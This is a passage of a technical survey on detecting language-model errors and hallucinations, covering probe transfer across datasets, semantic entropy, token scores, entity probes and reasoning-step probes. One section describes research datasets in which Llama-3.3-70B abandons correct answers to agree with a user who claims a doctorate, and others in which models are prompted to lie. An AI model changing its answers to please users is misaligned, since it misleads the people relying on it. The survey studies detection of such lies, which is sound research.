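### From one task to another

Orgad and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. The datasets included trivia, film roles, mathematics, pronouns and the sentiment of film reviews. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely did better than the lowest logit in the exact answer, a score that needs no training. The AUROCs therefore aren't strong evidence of a general truthfulness direction. When probes did beat the logit score, the training and test tasks mostly needed similar skills, such as recalling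 facts or common-sense reasoning. Probes also transferred better from trivia to mathematics than the other way round, which Orgad and colleagues couldn't explain.

Even these modest figures overstate how well the probes work on new datasets. When a probe had an AUROC below 0.5, Orgad and colleagues reported 1 minus that value, so a probe that ranked answers backwards and scored 0.3 counted as 0.7. Reversing the scores makes sense when testing whether two datasets share a direction, but a user without labelled answers wouldn't know when to do it. Orgad and colleagues also used the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset.

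Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for a geometric reason for these failures. They used seven datasets: three of general knowledge (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), one of reading comprehension, one of biology and two of school mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions, a language model graded the answers, and a logistic regression probe predicted the grades from Qwen's last layer. Probes trained on one general-knowledge dataset worked on the other two but not on biology or mathematics, and probes trained on biology or mathematics did not work on other subjects. Phi-4 Mini and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

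The probes' directions also differed. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, were above 0.7. Across all pairs, similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with how well a probe transferred, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer. "Orthogonal" describes these directions only loosely. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two unrelated directions in 3,584 dimensions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so two probes with a cosine well below 0.5 can still have something in common.

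Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the 3,584 entries and did about as well as ordinary ones. For most pairs of tasks, the probes shared less than 15% of their entries, compared with over 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that two probes use different information, because when two entries carry much the same information, a sparse probe may keep either one.

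Training on several datasets did not solve this problem in experiments by Azizian and colleagues. A probe trained on six of the seven datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. They then used labelled answers from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted sum of the directions of the six datasets' individual probes. This also did worse than the probe trained on the seventh, so that probe's direction must lie partly outside the space spanned by the other six. A more flexible detector, which sent each answer to one or more of 16 small networks, did no better than the linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

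In a two-dimensional map of the hidden states, biology and mathematics answers formed separate clusters, and the difference between correct and incorrect answers was small compared with the distance between the clusters. This suggests that a probe trained on one subject can fail on another because its training data contains no examples of how correct and incorrect answers differ there.

### Five degrees of shift

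Earlier studies of transfer are hard to compare. Stacey and colleagues found that no two tested the same combination of datasets, and 54% tested only one kind of shift. Their framework, ProbeDrift, keeps the test data and the number of training examples (1,800) fixed and changes only where the training examples come from. They trained over 2,000 probes this way.

The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three datasets with answers about two words long. The probe is the small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell introduced, applied to hidden states averaged over the answer's tokens. Sequence probability needs no training, so its score is the same in every row.

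| Training data | Probe, middle layer | Probe, last layer | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training set | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Nine other datasets, both questions and summaries | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other question set (medical) | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Three summarisation sets | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One summarisation set (dialogues) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

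The middle-layer probe beats sequence probability only on the dataset it was trained on. Of the other methods that Stacey and colleagues tried, only one beat sequence probability on unfamiliar data. The methods that did not include several that use attention weights or the distance between an answer and the training data. The one that did scored 0.59 after training on nine other datasets, and it uses sequence probability as one of its inputs. With Gemma-2-9B, the middle-layer probe scored lower than sequence probability (0.64) even on the dataset it was trained on (0.58), and it scored between 0.11 and 0.35 on other datasets.

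The rows run from the mildest shift to the most severe, but the scores don't fall steadily. Probes trained on a single medical question set scored lower than probes trained on summaries, even though both were tested on questions. Training and test sets can differ in answer length, difficulty and variety as well as in task, and Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings mix these factors. Scores also varied with the random seed. In the harder settings, averages over three datasets had a standard deviation of about 0.05, so small differences between rows mean little.

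The relationship between hidden states and correctness changes from one dataset to the next. Each dataset's hidden states still contain information about correctness, because linear probes worked well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. Using four times as many training examples raised the middle-layer probe's score on unfamiliar data by at most 0.04, so a lack of training data is not the main problem.

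On datasets with longer answers, averaging about 37 words, the middle-layer probe scored 0.32 when tested on the dataset it was trained on and between 0.03 and 0.12 on others. Sequence probability did not help on these longer answers, scoring −0.01.

These figures depend on the grader. Stacey and colleagues mostly used AlignScore, a small model that estimates how far the reference answer supports the model's answer. When GPT-5 graded the short answers, the middle-layer probe's PRR was 0.68 when the training and test data came from the same dataset and between 0.31 and 0.55 when they came from different ones, a somewhat smaller loss than with AlignScore. The choice of grader mattered far more for long answers. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, a probe trained and tested on GPT-5's grades scored 0.69 after training on PubMedQA itself, 0.31 after training on nine other datasets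 and 0.46 after training on summaries. But a probe trained on GPT-5's grades and tested on AlignScore's had a PRR of −0.08 even when the dataset stayed the same. The two graders evidently apply different standards to long answers, and a probe learns the standard used to label its training data.

### Style, subject and source

Moving to a new dataset changes many things. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto separated three of these changes in medicine. They took 500 exam questions from the MedQA dataset and paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clipped clinical notes and internet slang. They trained linear probes on the textbook versions, using four models with 2 to 8 billion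 parameters.

The probes' AUROC fell by about 0.10 on average when the same questions were presented in other styles, with the largest drop on clinical notes. It fell by only about 0.03 on medical specialties missing from the training data. On other exam datasets, it fell by 0.12 for MMLU-medical and 0.21 for MedMCQA, which consists of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Since MedMCQA is also about medicine, a change of subject can't explain most of that drop.

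Mishra and colleagues also rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions as case descriptions like those in MedQA, without changing the answers. They report that question format doesn't explain the drop in performance either. One remaining possible explanation is how the exam writers chose the wrong options, since a probe can learn one set of writers' habits, which may not appear in questions by another set.

The comparison between style and source is slightly uneven. For the other datasets, the researchers kept the layer chosen on MedQA, but for each style they reported results from the layer that did best on that style's test questions, which makes the loss from style look smaller.

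The experiment also differs from detecting a model's own errors, because the model judged supplied answers after the prompt "Is this answer medically correct?". The probe did no better than P(True), the probability the model gave to "Yes", so it may largely have been detecting the verdict the model was about to write.

### Design choices that help

Some design choices hardly affect how a probe performs on the dataset it was trained on but make a large difference on other datasets. Stacey and colleagues varied these choices one at a time and averaged the results over Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. When they trained probes on summaries and tested them on questions, probes on the middle layer had a PRR of 0.25 and probes on the last layer had −0.05, although the two were close on the training dataset (0.58 and 0.52). Averaging the hidden states over all the answer's tokens gave a PRR of 0.25,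 against 0.09 for the last token alone, and these two were also almost equal on the training dataset.

The type of network made less difference. Adding or removing layers barely changed how well a probe transferred. On unfamiliar tasks, a single linear layer trained by gradient descent scored 0.26, about the same as the larger network. The linear layer scored only 0.05 when its best-fitting weights were calculated exactly.

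Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, concentrated on what goes into the probe. They compared 19 kinds of input on seven datasets, which they sorted by answer format into short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. These are AUROCs for linear probes on Qwen3-8B:

| Input to the probe | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format |
|---|---|---|
| Last token's hidden state at the last layer | 0.79 | 0.60 |
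| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Share of attention paid to the question rather than the answer so far | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Internal variance consists of three numbers. Two measure how much the hidden state changes from layer to layer, and the third is mean token entropy. A probe on these numbers has only three weights, so it can learn little that is peculiar to its training data, whereas a probe on a whole hidden state has thousands of weights. However, internal variance scores lower when the training and test data come from the same dataset, averaging 0.76 over five models, compared with 0.82 for the last hidden state.

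This is promising, but the ranking of inputs changed considerably when Srey and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-3-12B. The two measures of change across layers are also unreliable by themselves. A higher value went with correct answers in one dataset and with incorrect answers in another, so probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders.

Srey and colleagues also found that probes with more layers generally transferred worse than linear ones. A probe needed only about 128 to 256 labelled answers to do reasonably well on the dataset it was trained on. The best labels came from a language model that compared each answer with the reference answer. On science questions, these labels matched a person's labels 94% of the time, compared with 60% for labels from AlignScore.

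Their results also show that token probability isn't always a safe alternative. A probe on the average probability of the most likely token had an AUROC of only 0.57 when the answer format changed, and did no better on the format it was trained on. Many of these answers had to follow a template such as "Answer: yes", and the near-certain template tokens may have masked uncertainty about the answer itself.

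### General and specific directions

Other experiments have found truthfulness directions that work across many kinds of statement. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sets of results are right. They propose that a model's hidden states contain general directions that separate true from false in every domain, specific ones that work in only one domain, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain learns a mixture of these, and how well it works in other domains depends on how much it relies on the general ones.

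They wrote statements with five kinds of truth: by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, and in ethics. They also built two datasets about lying. For the first, on sycophantic lies, they asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions, then asked again after introducing a user with a doctorate who favoured another answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected and counted as a lie.

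Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but they scored only about 0.55 on the two datasets about lying. A probe trained on the pretend-dishonest dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, partly because that dataset labels true statements as lies. But a single linear probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best probe for that domain. Failure to transfer between two domains therefore doesn't prove that no direction works for both.

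Ying and colleagues then looked for directions specific to one domain. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, and repeated this several times. After also removing directions that several domains shared, they trained new probes on single domains. Each probe still worked on the domain it was trained on but performed close to chance on the others.

Further training can change which domains a probe transfers between, so a probe that transfers well on one version of a model may need retesting on the next. Before chat training, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but ethics) detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC dropped to 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one.

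### How both findings can be true

Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks, tested them on a seventh, and found that training on many tasks didn't help. Ying and colleagues found that it did, but their training data included every domain they tested.

An example shows how these results fit together. Suppose that the hidden states in each class are normally distributed with covariance Σ, and let Δ be the average for correct answers minus the average for incorrect ones. A probe with direction w then has

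$$\mathrm{AUROC}(w)=\Phi\left(\frac{w\cdot\Delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^{\top}\Sigma\,w}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. Take two dimensions and let Σ be the identity matrix, so that each entry has variance 1 and the two are uncorrelated. In dataset A, Δ is (2, 1), and in dataset B it is (−1, 2). The best probe for each dataset points along its own Δ.

| Direction of the probe | AUROC on A | AUROC on B |
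|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), trained on A | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| (−1, 2), trained on B | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| (1, 3), trained on both | 0.87 | 0.87 |

On A, the probe trained on A has w · Δ = 5 and a denominator of √10, which gives Φ(1.58) = 0.94. On B, its w · Δ is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0, so it does no better than guessing. The direction (1, 3) has w · Δ = 5 and a denominator of √20 on both datasets, which gives Φ(1.12) = 0.87.

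Training a probe on both A and B would find a direction that works for both, but a researcher who trained only on A and tested on B would conclude that the two datasets have unrelated truthfulness directions. The same problem arises with a dataset C whose correct and incorrect answers differ only along a third dimension. The probe trained on A and B gives that dimension no weight, so it scores 0.50 on C. Training on all three datasets would find a direction that works for all of them.

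Azizian and colleagues' results support this reading. A probe trained on all seven datasets, including the one it was tested on, scored only slightly lower than a probe trained on that dataset alone. A probe whose weights were the sum of the seven separate probes' weights, in the way that (1, 3) is the sum of (2, 1) and (−1, 2), did about as well. If all seven directions were perpendicular and as long as those in the example, their sum would score only 0.72 on each dataset. The actual loss was smaller, which suggests that the real directions overlap, or that answers to one task vary little along the directions for the others.

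The example also shows why a joint probe's success doesn't prove that the model has a shared representation of truth. If none of the differences Δ is a linear combination of the others, some direction will rank every dataset better than chance, and a space with thousands of dimensions has plenty of room for such differences. The joint probe may therefore be a sum of unrelated specific directions. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility. When they shifted the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it answered factual questions, most specific directions slightly increased its preference for the correct answer, but the general direction reduced it. The transfer among their five kinds of truth is better evidence for something shared, because each of those probes was trained on labels from only one kind.

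Ying and colleagues can also account for which pairs of domains transfer. In place of the ordinary cosine similarity between probes A and B, they use

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

where Σ is now the covariance of all the test data. This gives little weight to dimensions in which the data barely vary. Suppose that two probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), and that the first entry of the hidden state has a variance of 1 and the second only 0.01. The ordinary cosine is 0, but the weighted one is 0.99/1.01 = 0.98, because the probes give almost the same scores. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), against 56% for the ordinary cosine. Some of the low cosines in Azizian and colleagues' study may therefore come from dimensions that hardly matter.

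The 98% figure is less surprising than it looks, because the similarity formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and one of those probes was trained on the test domain. That probe was nearly perfect in these experiments, so agreeing with it is almost the same as being right. Calculating the similarity also requires having a probe trained on the test domain, which removes the need to transfer one from another domain.

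A probe can also fail when Δ stays the same but Σ changes. In the earlier two-entry example of truth and formality, the covariance correction raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.95 by subtracting part of the second entry from the first. If the two entries have the same variances in a new dataset but are uncorrelated, this subtraction only adds noise. The AUROC of the corrected direction then drops to 0.77, while that of the plain difference of means stays at 0.83. This may partly explain why the exactly fitted linear probes in ProbeDrift transferred so badly.

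### Tasks without labelled answers

Ying and colleagues recommend training on data that are as varied as possible, but warn that this can't guarantee coverage of every new case. Their evidence also comes from true and false statements and from lies, not from ordinary mistakes in a model's own answers. Srey and colleagues ran a test closer to everyday use. They trained probes on short answers from all seven of their datasets and applied them to longer texts about people, books, cities, films and other subjects. A language model split each text into single claims, and another labelled them true or false. The table gives the average AUROC over eight subject areas:

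| Detector | Labelled training data | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last hidden state | Seven short-answer datasets | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Probe on the last hidden state | 256 claims from biographies | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Probe on internal variance | Seven short-answer datasets | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Mean token entropy | None | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
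| Semantic entropy, five samples | None | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Srey and colleagues conclude that probes trained on structured inputs such as internal variance are a useful starting point when no labels exist for the new task. The results in the table cast doubt on this, because internal variance includes mean token entropy as one of its three numbers, and entropy alone did at least as well on all three models. Training the internal variance probe on seven datasets therefore gave no improvement over entropy. A probe on the ten highest token probabilities at each layer did a little better than entropy on Qwen3-8B (0.69) but not on the other two models.

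The probes also worked on hidden states from a model that had not written the claims. When the smaller Qwen3-4B read claims written by Qwen3-8B, a probe on Qwen3-4B's internal variance scored 0.69. Such probes can therefore check claims from models whose hidden states only the developer can see. The result also suggests that much of what the probes detect is how plausible or difficult a claim is for any similar model, rather than information specific to the model that wrote it.

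Another option is to use the probe only on familiar inputs. Stacey and colleagues tried this with Hybrid Back-Off, which measures how far an answer's hidden state lies from the training data. It ranks this distance among the distances of the training examples themselves and scales the rank to a number R between 0 and 1. The final score is a weighted average of the rankings from the probe and from sequence probability, and the weight on sequence probability is

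$$W=\min(R+0.5,\;1)$$

For an answer with R = 0.2, the method gives sequence probability a weight of 0.7 and the probe a weight of 0.3. If an answer is farther from the training data than the typical training example, the method gives the probe no weight.

On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, this method gave a PRR of 0.66 on the training dataset and 0.61 after training on nine others, better than either the probe or sequence probability alone. In the three harder settings it scored 0.57, the same as sequence probability, presumably because it had stopped using the probe for almost every answer. With Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.61 after training on nine other datasets, slightly worse than sequence probability alone (0.64). It also did worse than the probe alone on long answers, where sequence probability is close to useless. Llama's score for these on the training dataset fell from 0.32 with the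 probe alone to 0.20.

Azizian and colleagues kept the probe but tried to set a safer threshold for accepting answers. They trained on six tasks and aimed to accept at most 30% of the incorrect answers to the seventh. With the default threshold, the probe accepted 34% on average and more than 69% on some tasks. They then used conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from errors on held-back labelled answers. The standard version reduced the average to 25%, but the rate was still well above 30% on some tasks. A stricter version, designed for use on new tasks, accepted only 9% of incorrect answers but also only 24% of correct ones, because changing the threshold doesn't fix the probe's poor ranking of answers on a new task.

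## Long answers and chains of reasoning

Most of the detectors described so far give one score to a short answer. A biography or a legal summary makes dozens of claims, and a single score gives little information about any one of them. If an answer makes twenty claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole answer has only a 36% chance of being free of errors. Even a perfect detector of flawed answers would flag nearly two thirds of such answers, and the reader would still have to find the errors.

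Semantic entropy has a further problem with long texts. Two paragraphs rarely agree on every point, so ten sampled paragraphs will usually form ten groups, and the score reaches its maximum whether or not the model knows the facts. Researchers therefore score smaller units:

| Unit | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | "48" in "born in 1948" | Scores are available as the model writes | Most tokens assert nothing |
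| Named entity | "1948", "Brown v. Board of Education" | Clear boundaries in the text | Misses false relations between real things |
| Claim | "She was born in 1948" | Matches what a reader would check | Another step has to extract it from the finished sentence |
| Reasoning step | One sentence of working | Shows where the reasoning went wrong | A later step may correct it |
| Whole answer | A biography | Needs only one label | Doesn't locate the error |

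*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) defines a claim as a single factual assertion that evidence can support or contradict, and that makes sense without the rest of the response. Checking claims can catch some errors that checking entities would miss. For example, in "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy is real, but the person may never have been elected to it.

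### Semantic entropy for single claims

Farquhar and colleagues found that resampling each sentence of a biography doesn't work well, because the new sentence may cover the person's family instead of their profession. The samples then differ because the model could mention many things next, even if it knows all the facts. Their procedure keeps to one topic by asking questions:

1. **Split the text.** A language model lists the factual claims in the biography.
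2. **Write questions.** For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim would answer, without giving away the facts in it.
3. **Answer again.** The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The prompt includes the text that came before the claim.
4. **Compute the entropy.** The software groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning and computes discrete semantic entropy. If more than half of the answers are refusals such as "unknown", it sets the entropy to its maximum.
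5. **Average** over the six questions.

Including the original claim ties the score to what the biography actually said. But it also has an odd effect. Suppose the biography gives a birth year of 1948:

| Three new answers | Entropy with the original "1948" |
|---|---|
| 1948, 1948, 1948 | 0 |
| 1948, 1948, 1951 | 0.56 |
| 1951, 1951, 1951 | 0.56 |
| 1948, 1951, 1953 | 1.04 |
| 1951, 1953, 1957 | 1.39 |

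The second and third rows have the same score, even though two of the three new answers support the claim in the second row and every new answer contradicts it in the third. The share of new answers that match the claim would distinguish these cases. Averaging over six questions may reduce the problem, since other questions may give different patterns.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the procedure on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them wrong. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True) that also showed GPT-4 the new answers. However, the P(True) version did slightly better on the accuracy of the claims left after removing the most doubtful 20%.

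The test is small, and the method takes a lot of computation. A biography with seven claims needs 126 new answers, plus 14 prompts to write the questions. The main source of error was question writing, because some questions missed the obvious point of the claim.

### Token probabilities flag too much

Token-level scores need no new samples, and each applies to a specific place in the text. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5. The text was divided into 18,785 "entities", which include predicates and phrases as well as names (*Enoki*, 2026). GPT-4o labelled each entity using existing true-or-false labels for the claims in the biographies, and the researchers checked its labels. About 15% of the entities were wrong.

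The table gives results for Llama-3-8B from the first version of *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025). Precision is the share of flagged entities that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong entities that the detector flags. Both depend on the threshold, which here maximises F1, their harmonic mean. The last column can be calculated from precision, recall and the 15% error rate.

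| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Entities flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 62% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 76% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 29% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 26% |

Claim-conditioned probability ignores alternative tokens that neither agree with nor contradict the chosen one. SAR gives more weight to tokens whose removal changes the meaning of the sentence. Focus counts only keywords such as names and numbers, adjusts for how common each word is, and adds uncertainty from earlier tokens in proportion to the model's attention to them.

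Yeh and colleagues conclude that scores based on single-token probabilities over-predict errors. The choice of threshold exaggerates this, because when a score carries no information, the best F1 comes from flagging everything, as happened with claim-conditioned probability. Its AUROC of 0.57 is the more basic problem, since chance is 0.5.

Part of the explanation is that models are less certain about the first few words of a sentence, when it could still go in many directions, but make more errors near the end. Only 9% of the first six words were wrong, compared with 36% of the last six. Focus partly corrects for this by carrying uncertainty forward to later words, but it also flags many correct names, such as the film title "A Bronx Tale".

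These results probably understate how useful token probabilities are. GPT-3.5 wrote the biographies, but Llama and 16 other models supplied the probabilities, so the scores measured how surprising the text was to a different model.

### Probes that flag invented entities

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They collected over 20,000 prompts asking for detailed answers about specialist topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity in the models' answers and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinated.

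The labels are useful but noisy. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. In texts with deliberately inserted errors, the labeller found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Counting "insufficient information" as an error may also teach a probe to flag facts that are merely obscure.

The probe computes a probability p_i for each token from its hidden state, at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. In "born in 2002", only the last token may be wrong, so training every token of a wrong entity to score high would teach the probe something false. The loss therefore combines two terms:

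$$L=(1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s \mathrm{BCE}\bigl(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\bigr)$$

BCE is the logistic regression loss for one item, y_i and y_s are the labels of token i and entity s, and w_i is 10 for tokens inside entities and 1 elsewhere. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. At first the probe learns from every token, and later only one token in each wrong entity has to score high.

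The study also trained LoRA probes, which add small trainable adjustments to the model's own weights. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Test data | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers, not in training | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
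| Mathematics, not in training | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage over semantic entropy on long answers is partly due to how Obeso and colleagues adapted semantic entropy. They cut the text just before each entity and sampled ten continuations. These can differ because the model could mention something else, which is the problem that the question-writing procedure was meant to avoid. The TriviaQA scores are also inflated, because the test kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA (0.94 against 0.92).

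The medical result is the most encouraging. In ProbeDrift and in the open-ended test of Srey and colleagues, probes transferred poorly to long answers. The probes here had about 25,000 training answers on many subjects, most of them long, and the same labeller judged both the training and test answers. Training on long answers seems to matter. On long answers, probes trained only on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers. When tested on TriviaQA, the probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on TriviaQA.

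LoRA probes also worked on other models' answers, where their AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. This is consistent with Srey and colleagues' result for claims written by a different model.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. Suppose an answer contains 100 entities, 15 of them invented. At a threshold that flags 10% of the correct entities, the LoRA probe for the 70-billion-parameter model finds about 11 of the 15 invented ones and also flags 8 or 9 of the 85 correct ones. Obeso and colleagues also tested the probes on short factual questions, stopping the model whenever a token's score passed a threshold. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

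### Stating a confidence for each claim

Asking a model whether its own sentences contain hallucinations works much less well in long answers. When Obeso and colleagues asked the two Llama models this about a sentence they had written, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the models on this task barely helped.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason about a question and then list its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. They first rewarded correct claims and accurate confidence together, adding a Brier term to the reward as Damani and colleagues had done for single answers. About 95% of the model's confidences ended up above 0.9. Liu and Wang explain that two sampled answers contain different claims, so the difference in reward depends mostly on which claims are correct and very little on how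 accurate the confidences are.

Their solution was to train the two skills separately. They first gave the model pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidences, and trained it to prefer the version whose confidences matched the facts. Then they rewarded the claims alone, leaving the confidence tokens out of the update:

$$r=\sum_{k}(z_k-0.6)$$

Here z_k is 1 if claim k is correct and 0 otherwise. A claim that is correct with probability p adds p − 0.6 on average, so including it helps only if p is above 0.6. This is the answer-or-pass rule of Kalai and colleagues, applied to each claim.

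| Questions | Correct claims, before and after training | AUROC, token probabilities before training | AUROC, stated confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77% → 84% | 0.541 | 0.667 |
| LongFact | 75% → 90% | 0.591 | 0.669 |
| Biographies | 46% → 66% | 0.691 | 0.676 |

The model became more accurate on all three sets, but its stated confidence was still a fairly weak detector and no better than token probabilities on biographies. The comparison isn't exact, because the trained model wrote different claims. Removing many of the easy errors may also have made the remaining ones harder to detect.

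When each claim has its own confidence, rather than one score covering the whole answer, software can drop the claims below a threshold and have the model write its final answer from the rest. This raises accuracy but also leaves out some true claims. *LoVeC* (2025) instead states confidence for each sentence and treats factuality as a matter of degree, so a sentence can count as partly right.

### Errors during reasoning

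Unlike biographical claims, which are often independent, the steps of a calculation depend on each other. One wrong step can invalidate everything after it, or the model can correct it later. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each sentence of reasoning two labels. The step label records whether the sentence introduces an error, and the prefix label records whether the reasoning up to that point rests on one. A correct deduction from a false premise can therefore be labelled as a correct step in an incorrect prefix.

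Claude 4.5 labelled about 200,000 steps from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each step, the researchers averaged the hidden states of its tokens, giving the last token about 2.7 times the weight of the first. They then trained one probe for each label, and the prefix probe also received the step probe's score as an input.

| Model | AUROC, errors in single steps | AUROC, whole chain, from the last step |
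|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.93 | 0.92 |

With Llama, the step probe found about a third of the errors in the first third of the chain and over 80% of those in the last third. Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to weaker evidence early on. But AUROC was higher for early steps (0.89) than for late ones (0.82), so the probe was better at separating wrong steps from correct ones early in the chain. The low recall there probably comes mostly from using the same threshold throughout, even though errors are rarer at the start. A lower threshold for early steps should catch more of the early errors.

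The prefix score rose quickly after an error but fell only after several correct steps. A system that stopped the model whenever this score was high would therefore interrupt some chains that had already recovered. The labeled data were also somewhat cleaner than real use, because the annotation took account of whether the final answer was right and the researchers removed chains with implausible sequences of labels, such as a jump from bad reasoning to a correct answer.

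### Hard questions and wrong answers

Part of a probe's success can come from detecting which questions are hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) distinguishes across-question discrimination, which is how well a detector ranks answers to different questions, from within-question discrimination, which is how well it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one to the same question. Difficulty can't help with the second, because it is the same for both answers.

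Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, and half the questions are of each kind. A detector that only recognises easy questions gives every answer to one the same high score. Easy questions supply 75% of the correct answers and 12.5% of the incorrect ones, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=0.75\times0.875+\tfrac12\,(0.75\times0.125+0.25\times0.875)=0.81$$

Its within-question AUROC is 0.5, as is that of semantic entropy, which also scores the question rather than the answer.

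If the model in the example recognises the hard questions and declines them, its accuracy on the rest rises from 60% to 90%. A system could also pass the hard questions to a stronger model or a person, perhaps before generating anything. But recognising difficulty doesn't help to choose between two answers to the same question, so accuracy when choosing stays at 60%. A detector that picks the correct answer in 74% of pairs where only one is correct would raise this to 67%, if the two attempts are independent. Stopping a bad chain of reasoning and starting again also depends on telling good attempts from bad ones at the same question. If the detector has only recognised that the question is hard, the new attempt is just as likely to fail.

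Kirin measured both in Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. A probe can therefore use hidden states from all four passes. The model answered logic puzzles by writing out its reasoning. Earlier versions of the study had probed everything before the line marked "final answer", but in 56% of the answers checked, the model had already stated the correct conclusion by then. The later test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded answers in which the model had stated a conclusion by that point.

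On the first set of puzzles, the probe had an across-question AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token probabilities. On a second, harder set, token probabilities combined with facts about the puzzle, such as the length of the proof, reached 0.681, about the same as the probe's 0.683. Adding the probe to this combination raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the increase could be due to chance.

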